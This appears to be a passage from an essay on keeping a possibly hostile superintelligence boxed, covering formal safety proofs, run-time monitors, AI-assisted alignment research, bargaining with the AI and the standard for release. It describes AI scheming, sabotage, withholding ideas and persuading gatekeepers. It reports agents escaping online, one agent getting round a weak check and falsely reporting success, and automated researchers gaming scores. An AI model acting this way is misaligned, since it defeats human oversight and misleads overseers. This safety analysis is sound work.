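In 2023 Omohundro and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that systems with proofs of safety are the only path to controllable AGI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) describes the three parts such a system needs for a quantitative safety guarantee. The world model describes mathematically what may follow from the AI's actions. The safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier shows that the AI meets the specification within the world model, or at least puts a reliable upper limit on the probability that it does not.

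A heating controller is a simple example. The specification is that the room must stay between 18 and 22 degrees. According to the world model, the room warms steadily by 0.5 to 1.5 degrees every ten minutes when the heater is on, and cools steadily by 0.2 to 1 degree every ten minutes when it is off. The ranges allow for changes in the weather and in the number of people present. Every ten minutes, the controller reads the thermometer and turns the heater on if the temperature is below 20 degrees, and off otherwise.

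| Temperature at one reading | Heater | Window | Change in ten minutes | Temperature at the next reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to just under 20 | On | Shut | Up by 0.5 to 1.5 | 18.5 to just under 21.5 |
| 20 to 22 | Off | Shut | Down by 0.2 to 1 | 19 to 21.8 |
| 18 to just under 20 | On | Open | Down by 0.5 to 1.5 | 16.5 to just under 19.5 |
| 20 to 22 | Off | Open | Down by 2.2 to 3 | 17 to 19.8 |

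The first two rows of the table are the whole proof. If the room is between 18 and 22 degrees at one reading, it stays in that range until the next. The same argument applies to the following ten minutes, and to every ten minutes after that. The proof covers an unlimited future without predicting the temperature at any moment. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to prove something about an AI whose individual decisions nobody can foresee.

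### An open window

Now somebody opens a window on a cold day, and the room loses an extra 2 degrees every ten minutes. A room at 20 degrees with the heater off falls to between 17 and 17.8 by the next reading, and even with the heater on it keeps cooling. The proof is still correct and the controller is working as designed, but the proof only covers rooms that warm and cool as the model describes, which this room no longer does with the window open.

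Dalrymple and colleagues ask for a world model that covers all future effects relevant to the specification and, if possible, overestimates the range of what could happen. It can leave out everything else. A builder who includes open windows in the model will find that the proof fails because the heater is too weak, and can then fit a stronger heater or promise less. But the builder has to think of windows first. With a superintelligence, the builder might leave out a way of influencing people that no psychologist has discovered.

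A superintelligence that wants something its specification forbids could exploit any effect that the model leaves out, whereas a thermostat won't look for windows to open. The builders therefore can't take comfort from how rarely those gaps cause failures by chance.

One precaution is to check at run time whether the world still fits the model. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's May 2026 plan for a British research programme, includes such monitoring as an extra layer of defence. In the model, the room never cools by more than 0.1 degrees a minute. With the window open and the heater off, it cools by at least 0.22. A monitor that reads the thermometer every minute can raise the alarm before a room that started at 20 degrees falls below 19.7. If it also turns the heater on at once, somebody has at least 11 minutes to shut the window before the room falls below 18 degrees. Eleven minutes is enough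 time to shut a window, but OpenAI's staff needed two and a half hours to stop an agent that had got online in September.

### Proofs from authors nobody trusts

A proof can be very hard to find, but it is easy to check if the author writes out every step. For example, finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,633 takes a while by hand, but checking that 89 times 97 is 8,633 takes a minute. The check works whether or not the person who suggested those numbers is honest.

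A formal proof is a long list of lines, each following from earlier lines by one of a few fixed rules. Checking a proof only requires comparing each line with those rules, which takes no insight into the subject, so the checker can be a short program that people read in full and test thoroughly. They can also write several checkers independently. The proof can therefore come from a stranger, a rival company or a boxed AI. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple adds that an AI will find it much harder to cheat a proof checker than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case and tests cover only some.

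A proof checker guarantees only that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. An untrustworthy author could add a convenient assumption, or prove a statement that looks like the right one but isn't. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) describes precautions for proofs written by AI agents in Lean, a language for formal proof. The agents work in an isolated sandbox, Lean's small trusted core checks their proofs, and a separate audit lists the assumptions each proof depends on.

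*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes a project in which AI agents wrote security software and proved it correct. Some defects survived proof, which shows why people must still read the statements being proved. One encoder was correct for only one choice of settings. A procedure for deriving encryption keys put things in the wrong order and still passed every check. On another occasion, an agent got around a weak check and reported success. These agents were doing a job they had been told to do, whereas a superintelligence that wanted to mislead its keepers could hide a flaw in a specification much more skilfully.

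### What AI systems could prove by late 2026

AI has made formal proof much faster. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents had proved key security properties of the encryption behind the messaging app Signal. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, the project took four weeks, and the agents wrote about 1.2 million lines of Lean about the protocol's mathematics and 5.3 million more about the compiled program that runs on a phone. Reading all of them at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take 226 days.

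ETV Bharat (2026), in a report in Punjabi, explains that human experts still reviewed every formal specification. As a test, the researchers put two old bugs back into a copy of the code, and the system proved that both versions were insecure. The agents found no new flaws. Even this proof relies on a world model, a formal description of how the phone's processor and operating system behave. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* points out that the proof covers only parts of the protocol, not the whole app. In The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal's encryption*, Swarat Chaudhuri, one of the researchers, says there is "a long distance to go" before the method could cover all the world's software.

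Other projects from 2026 suggest that this was not a fluke:

- *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how parallel coding agents moved CompCert, a C compiler with a proof of correctness, into Lean in six weeks. Tom's Hardware gives six years for the original proof, though it is easier to translate a proof than to find one.
- For *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026), agents proved about 5,100 theorems about encryption software in 125,000 lines of Lean. The average cost was a few dollars per line of the original program, with wide variation.
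- *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026) is a mathematics paper for which AI agents found the proofs and formalised them. The human author chose the questions and checked the main definitions and statements.

At three dollars a line, a proof for a million-line program would cost only $3 million if the price per line did not rise with the program's size. But Ammann notes that proof effort has historically scaled badly with system size. More importantly, none of these proofs concerns the behaviour of a large AI model. Programmers could define exactly what the encryption software should do, whereas a language model consists of billions of numbers adjusted by training, and its useful behaviour has no comparable definition.

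For systems that contain such networks, Ammann hopes that AI can find compact certificates, mathematical objects that imply safety and are much easier to check than to find. In the heating example, the certificate is the range from 18 to 22 degrees, because it is enough to check that no single step takes the room outside it. Builders could also leave the network unproved, surround it with a monitor and a simple backup controller, and prove that the combination is safe. This uses the same approach as the yes-or-no program on a larger scale, and it works only for dangers that the monitor can detect in time.

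### ARIA changes course

The British government has funded this approach through its Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which gave Dalrymple's Safeguarded AI programme £59 million. The programme began in 2024 and aimed to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. Dalrymple hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a verified checking system. ARIA called this system a gatekeeper, though it would have been software rather than a person.

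ARIA cancelled a planned research team that would have trained AI specially for the task. It explained in November 2025 that general-purpose models had improved much faster than Dalrymple expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved £18 million from that work to tools that AI agents and people can use to write and check proofs. Ammann has since succeeded Dalrymple as director. In her 2026 plan, she considers timely international agreement on the checking system less likely than before, so the programme, which ends in 2027, now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

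ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page gives a blunter reason for the change, which is that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that companies might not make dangerous AI openly available. This is the rival-builder problem again, because a proof about one AI does not restrain the others. The programme's founders had counted on an agreement to restrain them.

The new direction could still help people who keep an AI in a box. Ammann cites an American defence programme that used software with proofs of correctness, including an operating system core called seL4, on real systems such as a manned helicopter. The software withstood sustained attacks by testers. OpenAI's agents got online in July through flaws in ordinary software, and proofs could eliminate many such flaws. Proofs would strengthen the claim that the box has no technical holes, but not the claim that the gatekeeper can resist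 persuasion.

### No formula for "good"

The main objection to a provably friendly AI is that nobody has an agreed formal statement of what "good for humanity" means, so there is nothing definite to prove. Yudkowsky admitted in 2001 that twenty futurists would give twenty different answers about which behaviour is friendly. His summary, "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity", was meant for people and would be useless as a specification.

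Even the heating specification is a poor statement of what people want. A clever enough controller could keep the room between 18 and 22 degrees by bolting the window shut. It would meet the specification more reliably than the simple thermostat, but the people inside would have no fresh air. The builder can add a requirement for fresh air and then look for the next omission. The list of requirements for a heater is short, but a specification of what is good for humanity would have to cover almost everything people care about.

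Better theorem-provers do not solve this problem. Ammann observes that as proofs become easier to produce, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to understand and check themselves.

Yudkowsky thought that some of the disagreement was really about facts. He imagined a world where people fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both parties want fewer accidents and disagree only about which side causes fewer, so a friendly AI could find out and do what both ultimately want. Where people's values differ, he hoped for an AI that understands how they judge what is friendly, and acts well even if every programmer has defined friendliness wrongly. That would be better than any fixed definition, but it makes a proof harder to get, because somebody would have to state formally what it means for the AI to have understood people correctly.

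Ammann treats the problem as partly political. Her programme includes research on how groups can deliberate about acceptable risks and bargain over conflicting preferences, so that specifications come close to what the people they affect would endorse on reflection. Legislatures do something similar, and most people accept laws they would not have written. But courts can interpret a badly written law and legislatures can amend it, whereas a released superintelligence might follow a badly written specification to the letter before anyone could change it.

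A more modest reply is to prove only that an AI is very unlikely to cause certain disasters, rather than that it is good. Ammann suggests specifications that limit the probability of harm relative to what it would be if the AI did nothing. This seems the best of the replies, because people who disagree about the ideal future can still agree on a few outcomes to avoid, such as an AI starting a plague.

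Proving that an AI won't cause a disaster still requires moral choices. If an AI designs a vaccine that saves a million people and kills ten who would otherwise have lived, it breaks a rule against causing any extra deaths but satisfies a rule that limits total deaths. Someone has to choose between these rules before anyone can prove that the AI follows the right one. The proof also needs a model of the world that covers every way the AI could cause the disaster, including by giving advice that leads people to cause it themselves. Engineers have good models of rooms and processors, but nobody has a comparable model of how billions of people would respond to a superintelligence.

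The length of the wait therefore depends on what the keepers want proved. At the 2026 rate of progress, proofs about the software of a well-designed box may be only a few years away. Proving that a released superintelligence will not cause particular disasters would need a far better model of human society than anyone has, and AI agents that write millions of lines of Lean a month do not obviously help build one. To prove that a superintelligence will be good for humanity, people would first have to agree on what "good for humanity" means.

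## Asking the boxed AI to help

A proof that people can check is useful even if it comes from an AI they don't trust. Keepers could therefore ask the boxed AI for the proofs, enhancement methods or brain-scanning techniques they are waiting for, and use the results to decide whether to release the AI or build a safer successor.

The boxed AI could help its keepers develop an alternative sooner. In the earlier example with rivals at 10 percent a year, an alternative that takes 30 years on average has a 23 percent chance of coming first. If the AI's help cuts the 30 years to three, the chance rises to about 62 percent, even if the extra conversation makes the box ten times as likely to fail. This assumes that the help is honest. If the AI might secretly sabotage the alternative, asking for help is still better than going without it as long as the chance of undetected sabotage is below about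 63 percent. On these invented figures, asking makes sense even if the keepers have serious doubts about the AI's honesty, but not if a trap is certain, as Brown expected in 1998.

### From a forum idea to a company plan

In 2021 an anonymous researcher proposed a cautious version of the plan to Yudkowsky. People would use AI only on well-specified problems, with a separate box for each application, and would accept an answer only if they understood why it was good. Yudkowsky replied that nothing people could check this way would be powerful enough to save the world. He thought an AI that designed molecular machines might be powerful enough, but that people could not reliably work out what its designs would do.

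Tor Økland Barstad, who describes his interest in the subject as a hobby, explored a bolder version in *Getting from an unaligned AGI to an aligned AGI?* (2022). He assumes a boxed superintelligence that can't break out through its software but may not be aligned, meaning that its goals may not match what people intend. It would understand what its keepers wanted and be extremely good at pretending to provide it. But a proof of a mathematical conjecture is harder to fake than most things.

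Barstad suggests that keepers ask for narrow programs as well as answers. For example, if they want to know how a new machine would behave, they could ask for a program that simulates machines, read its code and test it on machines that already exist. They could then ask a separate copy of the AI about the new machine and see whether its answer matches the program's result. Each program that passed its tests could help them check the next one. He doesn't claim to have a complete plan. He thinks people who followed his suggestions faithfully could bring the risk to well under 50 percent, though not to zero.

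*AGI-assisted Alignment*, the summary of his series, gives two reasons to prepare. The first superintelligence may arrive before anyone has solved the alignment problem, and extra layers of assurance would be useful even to people who think they have solved it.

AI companies have a related plan to use AI for alignment research. In 2023 OpenAI announced that it would try to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability. According to *Automated AI R&D and AI alignment*, Anthropic has also argued that alignment research will need AI's help. *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* describes an imaginary company, Magma, that uses aligned AI systems to work out how to build more powerful ones safely, while less cautious developers are close behind.

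*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes this plan as a chain. People start with an AI they have good reason to trust, and it helps them show that a slightly more capable one is safe. That AI helps with the next, and so on up to superintelligence. If each step has a 99 percent chance of being right, the chance that ten steps are all right is about 90 percent. At 95 percent a step, it is about 60 percent.

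The chain depends on the first AI not scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). Barstad's keepers can't assume theirs isn't. Their helper is already superintelligent and may be hostile, so they need answers they can check without trusting it.

### What keepers could ask for

| Request | Available check | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| A formal proof | A short program checks every step | The statement leaves out something important |
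| Software that traces neurons in brain scans | Experts trace a random sample by hand | A few mistakes in places that matter |
| A method of enhancing intelligence | Trials that measure the gain and the side effects | Harm that appears after the trials end |
| A training method that makes AI systems more honest | Tests that the method's author has not seen | The trained AI passes the tests but keeps bad goals |
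| A theory of how to align a superintelligence | Experts read it, argue about it and test what they can | A mistake that nobody notices until after release |
| Advice on whether to release the boxed AI | None that doesn't depend on trusting the AI | Release of a hostile AI |

Even with a formal proof, people have to judge the specification. A commenter on Barstad's essay thought that finding the right specification would be harder to hand over to an unfriendly AI.

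Keepers might ask the AI for a neuron-tracing program, which takes microscope images of brain tissue and marks which parts belong to the same neuron. They would ask for readable code that contains no message to them, and run it on an isolated computer. They would first test it on tissue that experts have traced but the AI has not seen, and reject it if it did no better than existing software.

If the program does better, the keepers run it on a whole brain, choose 1,000 neurons at random and have experts trace those by hand. The AI finished the program before anyone chose the sample, so it could not have designed the program to trace only those neurons correctly. If the program traced all 1,000 correctly, the keepers can be 95 percent confident that it got no more than about 3 in 1,000 wrong across the whole brain, whatever the AI intended.

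That may still not be good enough. Suppose the AI wrote the program to map 1,000 particular neurons incorrectly. In a fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons, the keepers would be almost certain to find at least one of them. In a human brain, with about 86 billion, their chance would be about one in 86,000. They could reasonably use the program to study flies, but they should not use it to upload a person who will help decide whether to release the AI unless software from an independent source produces the same map.

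### Is it easier to judge than to produce?

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop methods for training AI on human feedback, has argued that in almost every field of research and development, judging work is much easier than producing it. An engineer can spend a year designing a component that takes a day to test, and most physicists can follow discoveries they could never have made. If alignment research is similar, gatekeepers don't need to be as clever as the AI to benefit from its ideas.

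Yudkowsky thinks this fails for alignment. When someone suggested that people could check an AI's arguments and explanations, he answered that a hostile superintelligence could argue convincingly for false conclusions, so people would need a reason to trust it before reading what it wrote. Also, the engineer's component breaks on the test bench, but a mistake about a superintelligence's goals may have no visible effect until after release, when it is too late to try again.

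The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes a position between these two in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He thinks people have a good chance of automating alignment research safely, and that the difficulty of each part depends on how they evaluate it. In some research, people try to improve a number, such as a model's score on an honesty test. Other research resembles ordinary science, where people can run experiments and check the mathematics. In what he calls conceptual research, people have to judge ideas that no experiment or proof can yet settle, so they can only think and argue, as philosophers do.

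Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating research that people can test, but he thinks humanity has a weak record of judging conceptual work. He would therefore automate the testable research first and use it to find better ways of judging the rest. For example, researchers could put deliberate mistakes into philosophical arguments and test whether AI helps people spot the ones they had missed.

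A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research* was less hopeful, and suspected that capabilities research may be inherently easier to automate than alignment research, however hard people work on alignment. The commenter argued that developers can judge capabilities research by objective measures such as revenue and can recover from failures, but have only fallible human judgment for alignment and might not be able to recover from a single failure.

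Christiano's comparison with other fields also leaves out how much people rely on what they know about an author's abilities and intentions. Carlsmith gives the example of a detective who believes a suspect's detailed, consistent alibi partly because the suspect probably couldn't invent such a good one, though a superintelligent suspect could. Scientists who review a colleague's paper rely on similar assumptions, because they usually know that the colleague was trying to get the right answer. The same paper from a boxed superintelligence would be much weaker evidence.

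Carlsmith focuses mostly on AIs that do research about as well as the best humans. He finds getting safe research out of scheming AIs "quite scary" and thinks it would probably need strong ways of checking the work itself. A scheming AI might also hold back its best ideas, and its keepers could check everything they received without learning what it had left out.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that even AIs with no wish to deceive could leave people confident in a wrong conclusion. Training rewards work that human judges approve of, so the remaining errors tend to be ones those judges miss. AIs also make mistakes that no person would make, and reviewers may not think to look for them. Even if every study is sound, people may combine their results badly. Ten studies that assume the AI can't recognise a test may all be wrong for the same reason, just as keepers with the same training may all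 fall for the same argument. AIs doing research are especially likely to share such an assumption if they are built from the same model.

Christiano's claim therefore holds well for the first rows of the table but poorly for the last. Yudkowsky thinks the requests whose answers can be checked are not enough to make a difference. This is less clear if they include ways to enhance or upload people, who could then do the conceptual research themselves. Carlsmith mentions AI help with brain emulation for this reason, though he considers it unwise to count on it.

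### The same model with and without a score

Two studies from the summer of 2026 tested how well AI can do each sort of research. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 was the main researcher in both.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave it problems with a score. They chose ten faults of language models, including deception, flattery and power seeking, that researchers can measure with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. For each fault, five AI researchers worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, inventing training methods and trying them on a small model. On each benchmark, a method's score was

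(*s* − *b*) / (1 − *b*),

where *b* is the small model's result before training, *s* is its result afterwards and 1 is a perfect result. A method that raises a result from 0.6 to 0.8 scores 0.5, because it closes half the gap. The AI researchers tried to raise the geometric mean of three to five such scores, which is zero if any one benchmark fails to improve.

For all ten faults, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark that the AI researchers never saw. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. When the AI researchers could use only one benchmark, their methods did not carry over to other tests. A sceptic would expect this, because a method can improve a model's score on one measure of honesty without making the model more honest.

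Chen and colleagues also paid 28 human researchers, who averaged 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours each on an idea. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the faults. On all seven, the best AI method beat the best human one, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the AI because the humans could not test their ideas and improve them. The AI's figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy results, so it is partly luck.

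Chen and colleagues classed 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating. In most of these cases, the AI reran the same method to get a higher score by chance. None of the 39 was among the methods they reported, but they note that the AIs were not trying hard to avoid being caught.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude questions that had no score. These were the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personalities language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model receives data unlike what it was built for. For each question, an AI agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model and additional money for computing. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as conference reviewers would.

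The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Within ten hours, the agents had dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak experiments, and they spent less than half of their budget for running the model. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went similarly.

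The agents also asked AI reviewers for criticism, and the reviewers raised many of the problems that the human authors later found. This supports Christiano, because Claude could recognise faults in a paper that it could not fix. Kirgis and colleagues caution that both papers were bad, so an AI reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as good. Their sample is also tiny, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. The team plans to test newer models, which may not fail in the same ways.

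The two studies fit Carlsmith's division well, but neither tests what would happen with a hostile superintelligence. Neither Claude nor GPT-5.6 Sol was far cleverer than the people judging it, and neither stood to gain anything comparable to escaping a box by fooling them. The rejected papers were also obviously poor. A paper that looks excellent but is wrong would be more dangerous to keepers, and studying that danger would require an author skilled at writing such papers and trying to get one accepted.

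### Bargaining with a boxed AI

If the AI may be hostile, keepers could try to give it a reason to cooperate. They could offer more computing time, more interesting work, a promise never to delete it, or eventual release. In return, the AI could offer research, an honest account of its goals, or a promise to behave well once released.

The simplest bargains are completed while the AI is still boxed. For example, the AI supplies a proof, people check it, and the AI gets an hour of computing time. Neither side has to trust the other for long, and each exchange gives the AI some evidence that its keepers keep their promises. But this works only for answers that people can check. If they reward the AI for an alignment theory because it looks good, they encourage it to make theories look good, whether or not they are correct. The reward may also be dangerous, because the AI can use the extra computing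 time to plan.

A promise about what the AI will do after release is worth much less. Before release, an AI that means to keep its word and one that means to break it will both promise the same thing. Afterwards, the keepers may be unable to punish the AI, and it may no longer need anything from them. Yudkowsky has said that, as far as he can tell, people effectively cannot verify that a superintelligence would keep a promise once they could no longer threaten it. He also thinks bluffing would fail, so any threat would have to be real.

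Some AIs would keep their promises anyway, because they value honesty or because they would lose almost nothing by doing so. An AI that could use the resources of a whole galaxy might not mind leaving one planet alone. But gatekeepers can rely on this only if they know what the AI values, in which case they would hardly need the promise.

The AI has the same problem with its keepers. They may promise to release it in ten years, but new managers might refuse, or a law might forbid it. If the AI thinks there is only a 10 percent chance that they will keep their word, it should value the offer at a tenth of what a guaranteed release would be worth. A contract enforceable by an outside court could help, and so could a record of keeping smaller promises. Keepers also shouldn't promise something they may be unable to do safely. If they offer release in exchange for a cure for cancer, and the AI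 delivers the cure but they still don't know its goals, they must either break their word or release an AI that is as risky to free as it was before.

### The standard for release

The AI's assurance that it is friendly is almost no evidence that it is, because a hostile AI would give the same assurance. Suppose the keepers think there is an even chance that the AI is friendly, that a friendly AI would certainly say so, and that 99 out of 100 hostile ones would too. The assurance should then raise their confidence from 50 percent to only 50.3 percent. If the AI warned them not to release it, they should take that more seriously, since few hostile AIs would have a reason to give such a warning.

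Evidence that an AI is friendly is useful to the extent that a hostile AI would be unlikely to produce it. If 95 percent of friendly AIs would pass a test, but only 5 percent of hostile ones would, a pass would raise the keepers' confidence that the AI is friendly from 50 to 95 percent. Nobody knows how to make such a test for a superintelligence that can recognise it and wants to pass.

How confident the keepers need to be before releasing the AI depends on how dangerous it is to wait. Suppose releasing it now has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and another year of research would reduce this to 5 percent. If the box has a 1 percent chance of failing during that year and rivals have a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of disaster while waiting is about 10 percent. The total risk of waiting and then releasing the AI is therefore about 15 percent, so the keepers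 should wait. If the research would reduce the risk of release only to 15 percent, the total would be about 24 percent, and they should release the AI now.

That conclusion is alarming for an AI with a one in five chance of causing a catastrophe. It also assumes that a friendly AI, once released, would protect the world from the rivals' AIs, and small changes in the inputs reverse it. The boxed AI would have every reason to tell them that the rivals were close, so its advice on this should count for no more than its assurance about itself.

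Independent evidence would have to come from something the AI could not shape. Proofs could rule out particular dangers, as far as their assumptions held. Tools that showed what the AI was trying to do could provide even stronger evidence. Carlsmith thinks that good enough tools would provide strong evidence even when nobody could judge the AI's work, and that just ruling out some kinds of deception would help. But he allows that an AI able to manipulate its own internal states might make the tools' results misleading. People would also need several kinds of evidence that don't depend on the same assumption, for the reason Bowkis and colleagues give.

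A successor might meet this standard more easily than the AI in the box, because its builders could choose a design that people can analyse. If the boxed AI contributed to the design, the builders would have to check those parts on the assumption that it might be hostile. They should also be able to explain in their own words why the successor is safe, because if the explanation makes sense only when the boxed AI gives it, they are still relying on its assurance.

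The people who make the final decision should preferably not be the ones who have talked to the AI for months. Those keepers know the AI best, but it has also had the most time to learn what convinces them. Assessors who see only the proofs, test results and records can still make mistakes, but the AI will have had less chance to influence which mistakes they make.
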